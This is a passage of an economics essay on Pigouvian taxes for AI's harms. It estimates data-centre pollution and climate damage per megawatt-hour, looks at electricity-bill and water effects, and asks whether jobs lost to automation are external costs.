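Britain is the clearest case of a government that kept a carbon price after abandoning the damage figure. Until 2009, its officials valued a tonne of emissions in policy appraisals by the estimated harm it did. Those estimates varied so widely that the Department of Energy and Climate Change replaced them with the cost of the most expensive cut the country would have to make to meet its emissions targets. Baumol and Oates had recommended in 1971 setting the target first and then the price.

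Under the new method, officials no longer had to predict harvests in 2150, but they did have to predict the cost of heat pumps and clean steel. The carbon value also came to depend on the target. After Parliament adopted a goal of net zero emissions by 2050, officials in 2021 raised the central value to £241 for a tonne emitted in 2020, with a range of 50% either side. The value rose because the country had promised to cut more carbon and the last cuts are the most expensive, not because officials had learned that carbon was more harmful.

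Britain charged less than its own method implied. Officials use the £241 figure to judge whether a railway or an insulation scheme is worth building, while a permit in the UK trading system costs £41. The same gap exists worldwide. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* (2024) reports that an expert commission thought a 2030 price of $63 to $127 a tonne was consistent with keeping warming well below 2°C. Governments can calculate a price from a target instead of a damage estimate, but legislators must still judge how much of that price voters and industries will accept.

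### What the prices did to emissions

Because recessions and cheap gas also reduce emissions, the better studies of carbon pricing compare firms or regions that pay the price with similar ones that do not. In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Communications*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 such evaluations of 21 schemes. They found that at least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21% where the effect was statistically significant. Correcting for journals' tendency to favour striking results lowered the range to 4% to 15%. Jessica Green's 2021 review of 37 studies was less encouraging. She put the typical reduction at between zero and 2% a year.

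In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), Colmer, Martin and colleagues matched French manufacturers in the EU trading system with similar manufacturers outside it and estimated that the system cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14% to 16%. They found no detectable fall in output and no sign that firms had moved polluting production to unregulated suppliers. Most of the reduction seems to have come from investment in cleaner production, which a tax on output alone would not encourage.

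So low carbon prices reduced emissions, but not by nearly enough to reach net zero. Kaufman (2026) argues in *What economists just don't get about climate change* that economists ask which policy cuts the next tonne most cheaply, whereas climate advocates want to put the whole economy on a path towards zero. This objection is strong where cheap cuts run out early, or where a new technology needs years of costly early use before it becomes competitive. But it is an objection to relying on a price alone, and does not cast doubt on the measured reductions.

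### Counting the tonnes

Some large power plants measure the gas in their chimneys continuously, but most firms calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. This is reliable because each carbon atom in the fuel joins two oxygen atoms from the air, so 12 tonnes of carbon become 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, and invoices already show how much fuel was bought.

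A government can therefore collect the charge at the point where the fewest payers are involved. The World Bank lists the Swedish, French and German schemes as "upstream", meaning that fuel suppliers pay and pass on the cost, so nobody has to inspect millions of cars and boilers. The EU's main trading system charges the installations that burn the fuel, and generally leaves out those with less than 20 megawatts of capacity. Emissions that do not come from fuel are harder to count. The methane from a cow, for example, depends on its feed and digestion. The OECD's *Developments in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* describes a Danish tax on farm emissions, planned for 2030, as the first of its kind.

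Imports raise a different problem because the emissions occur in another country. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a border charge to goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser, based on the emissions from making them. If a foreign producer does not supply verified data on its own plant, the importer must use a default emissions value for that product and country. Under rules the European Commission adopted in December 2025, most defaults carry a mark-up of 10% in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028.

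The mark-up gives some producers with above-average emissions a reason to report them. If five steel mills emit 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 tonnes per tonne of steel, and the default is their average of 2, the two dirtiest will not report because they can pay for less than they emit. A 30% mark-up raises the default to 2.6, so the mill at 2.5 now pays less by reporting, and only the dirtiest still gains by not doing so. A well-chosen default can therefore lead producers to disclose emissions data that the regulator has no power to demand, but it overcharges clean producers that cannot afford the paperwork.

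### Can a good base make up for an uncertain rate?

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a Polish power station does the same climate damage as a tonne from a Texan lorry. That uniformity matters more than it may seem, because the earlier formulas for unequal units and for a wrong rate t multiply together:

share = [(mean harm)² ÷ mean of squared harm] × [1 − (1 − t/mean harm)²]

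For carbon the first bracket is 1, so the average price of $21, a ninth of the right level, yields 21% of the possible gain. For an AI service in which one output in a hundred does all the harm, the first bracket is only 0.01, so even a perfectly calculated flat tax yields only 1%. On these assumptions, the carbon price achieves about twenty times as large a share of the possible gain as the flat tax.

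A good base makes a bad rate less harmful, but it does not correct the rate, since the second bracket is the same whatever the government taxes. At any carbon price, emitters first cut the tonnes that are cheapest to cut, and the government can raise the rate later without redesigning the tax. Tonnes also add up to a total that scientists can connect to a temperature, so governments can set a target. Among AI's harms, data-centre emissions share these properties, but a count of tokens does not add up to any known quantity of deception or lost work.

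Canada is the obvious case against emphasizing measurement so heavily. Its federal fuel charge had an excellent tax base, and the government returned most of the revenue to households. The rate rose from C$20 a tonne in 2019 to C$80 in 2024. The opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 Mark Carney, a new prime minister from the party that had introduced the charge, cut the consumer rate to zero from the following month. The World Bank also lists British Columbia's carbon tax and Australia's carbon price as abolished. France froze its carbon tax after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and the rate is still about €45 a tonne.

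An agreed damage figure would probably not have saved the Canadian charge. Canada's environment department already had an official social cost of carbon of about C$260 a tonne, more than three times the charge. Opponents mainly attacked what people paid at the petrol pump, and few disputed the count of tonnes. Canada's industrial carbon pricing, which has free permits and less visible costs, survived. The repeal is evidence that good measurement is not enough to keep a tax in place, though it does not show that a government could do without measurement. It therefore weakens any forecast that an AI tax would last because its base was sound.

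When the US EPA repealed its limits on vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions, it also ended manufacturers' duty to measure and report those emissions, the Congressional Research Service notes. Chemistry makes emissions easy to calculate in tonnes, but regulators have the figures only as long as the law requires someone to supply them.

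## What does AI's electricity use cost other people?

American data centres used about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, between 5% and 6% of what the country generated. Power stations burned coal and gas to supply much of it, and the carbon dioxide and fine particles they released harmed people who had no part in buying or selling the electricity. Governments already count both the electricity and most of the emissions, so a corrective tax rate should be easier to work out here than for AI's other harms. Households also complain about higher electricity bills, though only part of that loss is an external cost.

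### From megawatt-hours to dollars

The most detailed estimate is $24.6 billion of damage for 2025, from Muller's *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026). Muller used a commercial database that lists the power rating of the computers at each of about 2,800 working data centres. To estimate each site's annual electricity use, he multiplied that rating by the site's overhead for cooling and other equipment, by the hours in a year, and by 55%, the share of capacity he assumed was in use.

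Next he divided the total emissions of the power plants in each grid region by the electricity they generated, and applied that average rate to the data centres there. He used a pollution model called AP4 to estimate how the particles spread, how many people in each county breathed them and how many would die early. He valued each death at about $10 million, a figure the EPA had used, and each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190.

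Climate damage makes up $20 billion of the total, and deaths from air pollution the other $4.6 billion. Most of the climate damage will fall on people in other countries and later decades. The press article *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) obscured this by describing the whole cost as harm to the health of Americans living near data centres.

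Muller estimated the damage from AI alone at $3.7 billion by taking 15% of his total, because a 2025 International Energy Agency report estimates that AI accounts for roughly 15% of data centres' energy use. He writes that a precise share "remains out of reach". His total also includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage. A mistake in AI's share would change AI's total but hardly affect the tax rate, because a megawatt-hour drawn at the same place and time does the same damage whatever the computers are doing. If AI used 30% of the electricity, its damage would be $7.4 billion, but the damage per megawatt-hour would stay the same.

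The damage per megawatt-hour is the $24.6 billion total divided by 251 million megawatt-hours, or about $98. Muller's range for the total is $10 billion to $33 billion, but not every assumption behind that range affects the tax rate.

| Assumption | Total damage | Electricity used | Damage per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $24.6 billion | 251 TWh | $98 |
| Carbon at $50 a tonne, not $190 | $9.9 billion | 251 TWh | $39 |
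| Particles more deadly | $30.7 billion | 251 TWh | $122 |
| Sites run at 75% of capacity, not 55% | $33.6 billion | 342 TWh | $98 |

The highest total comes from assuming that data centres use more electricity. A tax collector would read the true quantity from the meter, so only the range of damage estimates, from $39 to $122, matters for the rate. By the formula for a wrong rate, a $98 tax would achieve 96% of the possible gain if the true damage were $122. If the true damage were $39, the same tax would cause a net loss 1.2 times as large as the gain from the right rate. A $60 tax would achieve at least 72% of the possible gain wherever the true damage fell in that range.

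That is a good result given the uncertainty, but the range covers only two carbon values. Muller's figures imply about 0.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At $8 a tonne, the top of the first Trump administration's range, the damage would be about $22 per megawatt-hour, and a $60 tax would do more harm than good. At the $1,200 that Bilal and Känzig estimate, the damage would be over $500, and the $60 tax would capture only 22% of the possible gain. The right tax on AI's electricity therefore depends on the social cost of carbon, which is disputed.

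Damage per megawatt-hour also varies by place. Among the ten states whose data centres do the most damage, it ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa, and in six of them it exceeds the average commercial price of electricity. When those states are weighted by their data centres' electricity consumption, the formula for unequal units implies that a flat tax would achieve 94% of the gain from setting a separate rate in each state. That estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that companies respond only by using less electricity where they already are. Companies can also choose where to build, and a flat tax would give them no reason to choose Oregon over Iowa.

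Muller also compares AI's $3.7 billion in damage with what AI might add to the economy. If AI raised American output by 1%, the damage would be about 1% of the gain. If it raised output by only 0.1%, the damage would be about 12% of the gain. He assumes these increases for illustration and hasn't measured them. The comparison is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to ban AI because of its pollution. It doesn't help set the tax rate, because AI's least valuable uses could still be worth less than the damage they do, like the last 20 hours in the invented town.

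### Which power station answers the extra demand?

Muller's $98 is an average, but a corrective tax should equal the damage from one more megawatt-hour. When a data centre switches on more computers, the nuclear plants and wind farms on its grid usually can't increase their output, since they were already producing all they could. The grid operator calls on a plant with spare capacity, often one that burns gas. Engineers call that plant's emissions per megawatt-hour the marginal emission factor. The average emission factor is the grid's total emissions divided by the total electricity it generates.

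Suppose a grid gets 60% of its power from nuclear and wind and 40% from gas. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives figures that work out at 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for gas and 0.93 for coal. The grid's average is then 0.16 tonnes, which at $190 a tonne suggests a tax of $30 per megawatt-hour. If gas supplies all the extra power, the right tax is $76. A tax based on the average can also be too high, as when a grid that burns a lot of coal has more wind power than it can use on a given night, because wind can then supply the extra power.

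| Source of the extra megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide | Climate damage at $190 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus wind or solar | 0 | $0 |
| Gas | 0.40 tonnes | $76 |
| Coal | 0.93 tonnes | $177 |
| Muller's national average, for comparison | 0.42 tonnes | $80 |

The national average happens to be close to the figure for gas, so Muller's rate may be about right nationally but wrong in most places and hours. If gas supplies the extra power half the time and surplus wind the other half, the best flat rate is $38, and it captures only half the gain from rates that change by the hour. A flat rate gives a company no reason to delay a job until surplus wind power is available. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, a 2026 paper on such scheduling, likewise argues that average factors misprice any decision to move computing between regions or hours.

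*Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) recommends average factors for describing the footprint of existing customers whose demand does not change, and marginal factors for decisions about new customers. Averages therefore suit Muller's estimate for 2025, which describes existing sites. They are much weaker for planned data centres, but he uses the same method there to estimate that these will add 210 terawatt-hours of electricity use and $21 billion of damage. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also uses averages, and for this reason leaves the effect of new sites to future research.

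A data centre will run for decades, and lasting demand changes which power stations companies build, so even the plant that responds tonight may be the wrong one to look at. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection in which renewables supply 45% of the world's data-centre demand through 2035, gas 25% and nuclear 20%. Generating a megawatt-hour from that mix would cause about $19 of climate damage, or $37 if the remaining tenth came from coal. These figures are probably too low. A solar farm that supplies a data centre might otherwise have replaced a coal plant, in which case the coal plant's continued emissions are part of the damage the data centre causes. Nobody can observe what companies would have built instead, so a long-run marginal rate has to be estimated with a model.

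### Health damage follows a different map

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated health damage alone in *Health-Informed Computing*, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*. They put it at $6.7 billion for American data centres in 2023, or about $38 per megawatt-hour. Muller's figure for air pollution is about $18. Some of the gap arises because Han and colleagues include illness, ozone and data centres' backup diesel generators, and their total comes to about $15 million for each death. They also rely on an EPA model whose projected emissions reflect the regulations of 2018.

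The twofold disagreement over health damage would matter much less for a tax that also covered carbon. Adding Muller's $80 of climate damage to each health figure gives $98 and about $118. A government that charged $98 when the true damage was $118 would still achieve 97% of the possible gain.

In the worst-affected counties, the health cost per household is about seven times the national average. Several are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres across the border in Virginia. A tonne of particles does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert, so using electricity where it emits the least carbon may not minimise the harm to health. Across 14 American grid regions, Han and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34) between the marginal health damage of electricity and its marginal carbon emissions.

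Researchers simulated a large technology firm that could shift work among its 13 American locations. When the firm minimised carbon emissions alone, they fell by 7% but its health damage rose by 3%. When it minimised health damage alone, that damage fell by 26% and carbon emissions by 1%. A carbon tax is therefore a poor substitute for a tax on health damage, and a government that wants to correct both harms needs two charges.

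The second charge would have to differ from plant to plant. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* is sceptical of corrective taxes, but accepts them for harm that varies if officials can easily observe the variation, as with congestion charges on roads. Particle pollution may qualify, since regulators know where every large power station is and roughly who lives downwind. Emissions from backup generators are harder to tax. In 2023, the diesel generators at Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of what their permits allow, but in a long power cut they could reach their annual limits within days. A tax on electricity from the grid would miss these emissions completely.

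### One data centre's turbines

A national model assigns each data centre a share of a region's pollution, but at Southaven, Mississippi, researchers could observe the pollution directly. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powers its Colossus 2 data centre there with gas turbines, which had reached about 1.8 gigawatts of capacity by July 2026. State regulators required no power-plant permit for the turbines because they treated them as temporary mobile equipment.

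Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the turbines. For each hourly scan, they calculated how much higher the level was within 5 kilometres of the turbines than 10 to 20 kilometres away. They then compared this local excess with the excess at the same hour and date in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, it rose by about half of the site's earlier average nitrogen dioxide level. This was the most unusual increase among 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020.

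They then checked for other causes. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it extended downwind from the site. It was strongest when the wind was too weak to clear the air. Construction work before the turbines arrived had produced no such rise, and two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain it. For a single site, this attribution is very strong, partly because the source was new, large and used by one company.

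Qiang and colleagues based their damage figure on a list of the turbines, not on the satellite data. They used typical emission rates and operating hours to estimate emissions of about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. They then used an air-quality model to convert these emissions into 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. This conversion is uncertain, and the estimate nearly doubled to 8.5 deaths when they replaced an older study of how deadly particles are with a more recent one. Both estimates leave out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

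Dividing $49 million by 1,900 tonnes gives a corrective charge of about $26,000 a tonne, or about $50,000 with the higher death count. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, a catalytic filter that removes most of the nitrogen oxides costs between $13,100 and $14,300 for each tonne it removes. The choice between the two charges may hardly matter, because an owner who faced either one throughout those 30 years would save money by fitting a filter. The formula for a wrong rate assumes that emissions respond smoothly to the charge, but here most of the possible reduction comes from the single decision to fit a filter, and any charge well above $14,000 a tonne is enough to prompt that decision.

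Whose deaths the tax counts, and whether it still applies after a turbine moves, would matter more than the death count. About 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, so if the state charged only for harm to its own residents, the rate would be about $4,700 a tonne, too low for anyone to buy a filter. At a 7% discount rate, a filter takes nine or ten years to avoid enough damage to cover its cost, but the authorisations last only a year or two, so the charge would have to keep applying when a turbine moves to its next site.

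The Southaven fleet also shows why it is better to tax emissions than electricity. At $26,000 per tonne of nitrogen oxides, turbines without filters do about $12 of nitrogen oxide damage per megawatt-hour and those with filters about $1, but an electricity tax would charge both the same. On-site power is also not necessarily worse than grid power. When Qiang and colleagues added sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the fleet's damage per megawatt-hour was about equal to that of marginal grid power, because some of that grid power comes from coal.

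However, a charge per tonne would require measuring emissions. The permanent power station under construction at the site will have to monitor its nitrogen oxide emissions continuously, but the temporary fleet does not have to. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

### Which part of a higher bill is a real cost?

PJM runs the electricity grid for about 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It pays power plants to be available in a future year, at a price set by auction. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), that price rose from $28.92 per megawatt a day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29. Data centres are a large part of the reason. When PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by 5,250 megawatts from one auction to the next, data centres accounted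 for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase.

Joseph Bowring, whose firm independently monitors the market, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction. He told Industrial Info Resources that all customers in the region bear this cost (*Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*). The $6.3 billion may not equal the external cost, so it may not be the right amount to charge the data centres.

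In a hypothetical region, households need 100 megawatts of capacity, which old plants supply for $30 per megawatt a day. A new data centre needs another 10 megawatts, which only a new plant costing $300 per megawatt a day can provide. Because every plant in the auction receives the same price, the price everyone pays rises from $30 to $300.

Households now pay $27,000 a day more, and the owners of the old plants, whose costs have not changed, receive all of it. The only new resources the region uses are in the new plant. They cost $3,000 a day, which is what the data centre pays for its own capacity. The households' loss is real, but it is a pecuniary effect, so a corrective tax on the data centre would be zero.

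In PJM, most of the increase appears to be a transfer, like the households' $27,000. The New Jersey investigation found that uncertainty about future demand and market rules has made investors reluctant to build, so much of the extra money goes to plants that already exist. Utility Dive reports that the same auction would have cost $29.7 billion without a price cap. The cap cut the charges by $13.3 billion without reducing the cost of running any power station, which shows how little the charges depend on the cost of supplying the capacity. A government may still want to take some of this money from generators and return it to households, but that is a decision about fairness and does not require an estimate of harm.

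Auction charges are also a poor guide to what households pay. PJM (2026) notes that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of retail bills. Some utilities own their plants or have long contracts, so they do not pay the full auction price.

Other parts of the bill do contain external costs. If a utility spends $100 million on lines and substations for a data centre and recovers only $60 million through the data centre's rates, other customers pay the remaining $40 million for steel and labour they did not need. The remedy is a better tariff, since the utility already knows what it spent. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved one for AEP Ohio, a utility in the Columbus area. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. This makes other customers less likely to have to pay for a project's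 lines if it fails.

Lower reliability is another real cost. The latest PJM auction left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, which raises the chance of power cuts for everyone. When a cap holds down the price of capacity, data centres' payments do not fully cover that risk.

*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) estimates such effects by treating the release of each large AI model as a sudden increase in electricity demand. It compares areas near the releasing company's data centres with areas elsewhere, before and after the release. Near the data centres, power cuts rose from about one a year for the average customer to between one and a half and two. If this estimate is right, the extra power cuts are an external cost that is not included in electricity bills. But a release date only roughly indicates when and where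 a company trains or runs a model, and the estimate depends on matching each model to particular sites.

Their better-known result, a 25% rise in wholesale prices in the Chicago area, deserves much less weight. They calculated it, rather than observing it in market prices, by dividing the estimated percentage increase in demand by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which generators raise output when the price rises by 1%. Their table gives an elasticity of 31.64 for Chicago, so a 25% price rise would require demand to grow by about 800%. Either the table mislabels the elasticity or the price figure is wrong. For another PJM zone, covering parts of Ohio and neighbouring states, they report an increase of only 2%.

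New demand can also lower bills, because much of what households pay covers poles, wires and other fixed costs that can be spread over more sales. If a utility has $100 million of these costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, they add 10 cents to the price of each. A data centre that buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and adds $10 million of costs lowers that to 8.8 cents, but one that adds $40 million raises it to 11.2. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see retail prices fall after inflation. Their data end before the jump in PJM's capacity prices, and spare capacity was easier to find then. The finding is still good evidence against assuming that every data centre raises other customers' bills.

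### Water

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley estimated that American sites directly used about 0.36 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour in 2023. Even if each cubic metre cost other users $2, a figure chosen for illustration, the damage would be about 70 cents per megawatt-hour, less than 1% of Muller's $98.

The cost could be high in a few places even if the average is low. A cubic metre of water matters a great deal in a desert town whose wells are running dry but very little beside a large river, so a water tax on AI set at one national rate would be too high or too low nearly everywhere. Water utilities already meter large customers. Where water is scarce, they can charge every user a price that reflects the scarcity, since a golf course does the same harm per litre as a data centre.

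### Should AI alone pay a carbon tax?

Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon tax on AI, arguing that carbon is one of its most easily measured harms. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* argues that a carbon tax on data centres might pass where a general one has failed, because voters dislike data centres as well as carbon taxes. The article proposes setting the rate at the global social cost of carbon. The *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would start much lower, at $20 for each tonne above a regional baseline.

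A tonne of carbon dioxide from a steelworks or a family car does the same damage as one from AI, which is a good reason to tax those emissions too, but it does not make a tax on AI alone harmful. If an AI company can avoid a tonne for $50 and that tonne would do $190 of damage, the world is better off when the company avoids it, whoever else goes untaxed. But the tax would achieve little. Going by Muller's figures, AI in American data centres causes about 16 million tonnes a year, roughly 0.1% of emissions from the world's power stations. Taxing AI alone would also be a needlessly expensive way to cut emissions, because AI companies would make cuts that cost up to $190 a tonne while other industries ignored cuts that cost $20.

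Avoiding the tax is harmful when the emissions just move elsewhere. A company might move its computing to an untaxed country, a risk that the IMF raises about its own proposal. Or it might sign a contract with an old hydroelectric dam, whose former customers then buy coal power instead. The company's taxed emissions fall to zero, but total emissions don't fall. The Senate bill is meant to prevent this by generally counting clean power only from plants that are new or would otherwise have closed or wasted their output.

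If d is the damage per tonne and r is the share of each avoided tonne that reappears untaxed, avoiding a tonne in AI really saves only 1 − r tonnes, so:

right rate = d × (1 − r)

If 30% of the avoided emissions reappear elsewhere, the right tax rate falls from $190 to $133. If half reappear, it falls to $95. A $190 tax would then be twice the right rate and, by the earlier formula, would produce no net gain. Anyone who proposes charging AI alone the full social cost of carbon therefore needs an estimate of r, the share that reappears, but neither Slow Boring nor the summary of Jiang's proposal includes one.

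A carbon charge on all power stations would avoid most of these difficulties. Each plant would pay for the carbon it emits, and the plant that runs to meet a data centre's extra demand would pass the cost on in that hour's electricity price. Nobody would have to work out which plant it was, or how much of a building's electricity went to AI. Those two problems arise only when a government charges one group of electricity users. The IMF, which suggested the tax on data centres' electricity, prefers a broad carbon price.

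The case for an extra charge on AI is even weaker where such a price exists. European power stations already pay about $85 a tonne, so even if a tonne does $190 of damage, only $105 remains uncharged. Their emissions are also capped. When a data centre there uses less power, its supplier needs fewer permits and can sell the spare ones to another polluter, so r is close to 1 unless officials cancel the spare permits.

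## Is a job lost to AI an external cost, and how large is it?

When a firm replaces a worker on $60,000 a year with software that costs $18,000, the worker loses that wage and the firm or its customers gain $42,000. If the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, the economy has gained a worker's output for $18,000 of computing. The lost wage is then a pecuniary effect, like the losses of Pigou's canal owners, so the corrective tax is zero.

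Economists have found that a job loss can have external costs when the worker does not quickly find an equivalent job. Taxpayers lose revenue, other firms lose customers, and workers who cannot borrow suffer hardship that slower automation would have spared them.

### Lost taxes and added benefits

Suppose the worker pays a quarter of her $60,000 in tax, and the remaining $45,000 is just enough to make her willing to work. If AI can do her job for $50,000, the firm saves $10,000 by replacing her. She is no worse off, because her free time is worth as much to her as her take-home pay. But the treasury loses $15,000, so society loses $5,000 overall. A $15,000 tax on replacing her would prevent this. The firm would still replace her if the AI cost $18,000, because its $42,000 saving would exceed the tax.

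If she also draws $10,000 in unemployment benefits, the treasury loses $25,000 over a full year out of work, or roughly half that if she returns to the same pay after six months. The right charge therefore depends on how long people like her stay unemployed, which nobody knows on the day of the layoff.

The 25% tax rate on labor comes from an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who put the American rate on equipment and software at about 5%. Michel disputes this comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, partly because employers can deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. Even if the estimate is right, the treasury loses the same amount when a worker is replaced by a cheaper foreign supplier or an ordinary spreadsheet. This supports taxing work less, or charging employers for every layoff, more than it supports taxing AI.

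AI could still leave the government better off overall. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner modelled several long-term scenarios for the American budget, and AI reduced federal debt in all of them, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP after three decades. The largest reduction came in a scenario where workers lost jobs and the gains went to people at the top, because the faster growth was still taxable. These totals weaken the claim that a tax on AI is needed to keep the government solvent. They don't show what one more layoff costs the treasury, since AI could raise revenue overall while some replacements, like the one at $50,000, still do more harm than good.

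### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that a displaced worker's income usually falls sharply and then partly recovers. A worker who can't borrow freely to spread the loss over many years may be so short of money that she would give up $1,500 next year to get $1,000 today. The firm's owners, who can borrow and lend at 5%, would provide $1,000 today in return for $1,050 next year. Both sides would gain from any repayment between $1,050 and $1,500, but no market offers such a deal.

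Slower automation can substitute for the loan the worker can't get. It keeps her pay higher in the early years, when she needs the money most, but reduces later output. Firms decide how fast to automate using the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect her early need for money, so they automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi show that a tax on automation, combined with programmes that influence how workers move between jobs, can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

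They then fitted a richer version of the model to American wages by occupation since 1980. In this version, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Social welfare rises by 0.20%. A 2022 draft of the paper also supported a tax, but it put the welfare gain at 4%, twenty times as much.

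Giving workers in automated occupations about $20,000 each, on average, would make them as well off as the tax would. This figure measures what the tax is worth to the workers who benefit. It isn't the external cost of a lost job, because it leaves out the losses to everyone else. If a government could lend or give displaced workers all the money they need during the transition, this reason for a tax would no longer apply. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that any government can, because the taxes needed to fund it would also do damage.

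### Lost customers

The argument that leads most directly to a dollar figure comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. In their model, N identical firms sell to the public, and each decides how many jobs to automate. A worker earns w, and AI does the same job for less. Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell, and a displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. The tax follows in four steps:

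1. Each displaced worker loses (1 − η)w of income.
2. The firms together lose ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of sales.
3. Because they share the market equally, the firm that automated the job loses only ℓ/N.
4. Its rivals lose the rest, so the corrective tax per job is ℓ(1 − 1/N).

For a wage of $60,000 and λ = 0.5, the results are:

| | 30% of lost pay recovered | 70% of lost pay recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost per worker | $42,000 | $18,000 |
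| Sales lost by all firms | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Tax with two firms | $10,500 | $4,500 |
| Tax with ten firms | $18,900 | $8,100 |
| Tax with very many firms | $21,000 | $9,000 |

Competition makes the problem worse in this model, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales itself and so needs no tax. The model also assumes that each additional job is harder to automate. If AI costs $18,000 and 30% of pay is recovered, a firm with many competitors automates until the cost of fitting AI to the next job reaches the full $42,000 saving. If the firms acted together, they would stop when that cost reached $21,000. They would automate half as many jobs, and both their owners and their workers would be better off. The firms can't hold to such an agreement, because each one gains by automating more, regardless of what the others do.

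A tax on profits would not help, because it takes the same fraction of a firm's profit however many jobs the firm automates, so the most profitable number of jobs to automate stays the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income fails for a similar reason, while retraining helps by raising η. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

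Neither λ nor η was measured in these examples. Because the model is linear, the earlier formula for the gain from a wrong tax rate applies exactly. A $9,000 tax would achieve 67% of the possible gain if the right tax were $21,000. But if the right tax were $9,000, a $21,000 tax would cause a net loss about three-quarters as large as the gain from the right tax.

### Does the spending disappear?

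The model covers a single market, and in its basic version the owners spend nothing there. But if they spend their $42,000 saving on new houses, builders gain the customers that the original firms lost. Across the whole economy that would be a transfer, which is the objection we began with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that some spending by owners reduces the problem but usually doesn't remove it, and that laid-off workers cut back in every market. This seems right if total spending falls, but the case for the tax largely fails if it doesn't.

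*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the same problem, a fall in total spending, in an economy with a central bank. If the bank does nothing, automation shifts income to people who save more of it, which can cause a slump with high unemployment. If the bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same automation produces a boom, and workers' consumption eventually rises too. But real wages have to fall at first, which in the model happens through inflation, and later the bank may find interest rates already at zero. The external cost of lost demand might therefore be close to nothing in one year and large in another, and a tax rate fixed in law could not change with it.

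Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, agree that lost demand can do harm but argue that the remedy need not be permanent. They study law practices, design studios and similar firms that can keep a team of specialists working with AI or let AI replace much of the team. A team earns more on each sale but costs the same in a bad year as in a good one. If every firm keeps its team, local wages support enough business to pay for all the teams. If every firm automates, business shrinks until no firm can afford to rebuild its team on its own. A levy on automated firms, paid directly to firms with teams, could move the economy back to the better outcome and would then fall to zero. The regulator would still have to tell the two kinds of firm apart. The model also places the AI supplier outside the region, so some of the spending the region loses reappears elsewhere.

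Nobody has shown that demand is currently falling for this reason. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can raise or lower long-run consumption, depending on productivity, retraining and who owns the gains, and places the United States near the boundary between the two. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

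The estimates for lost tax and lost customers also can't simply be added together. An extra dollar of unemployment benefit costs the treasury a dollar, but if the worker spends half of it at the firms losing customers, those firms' lost sales fall by 50 cents.

### How much displaced workers lose

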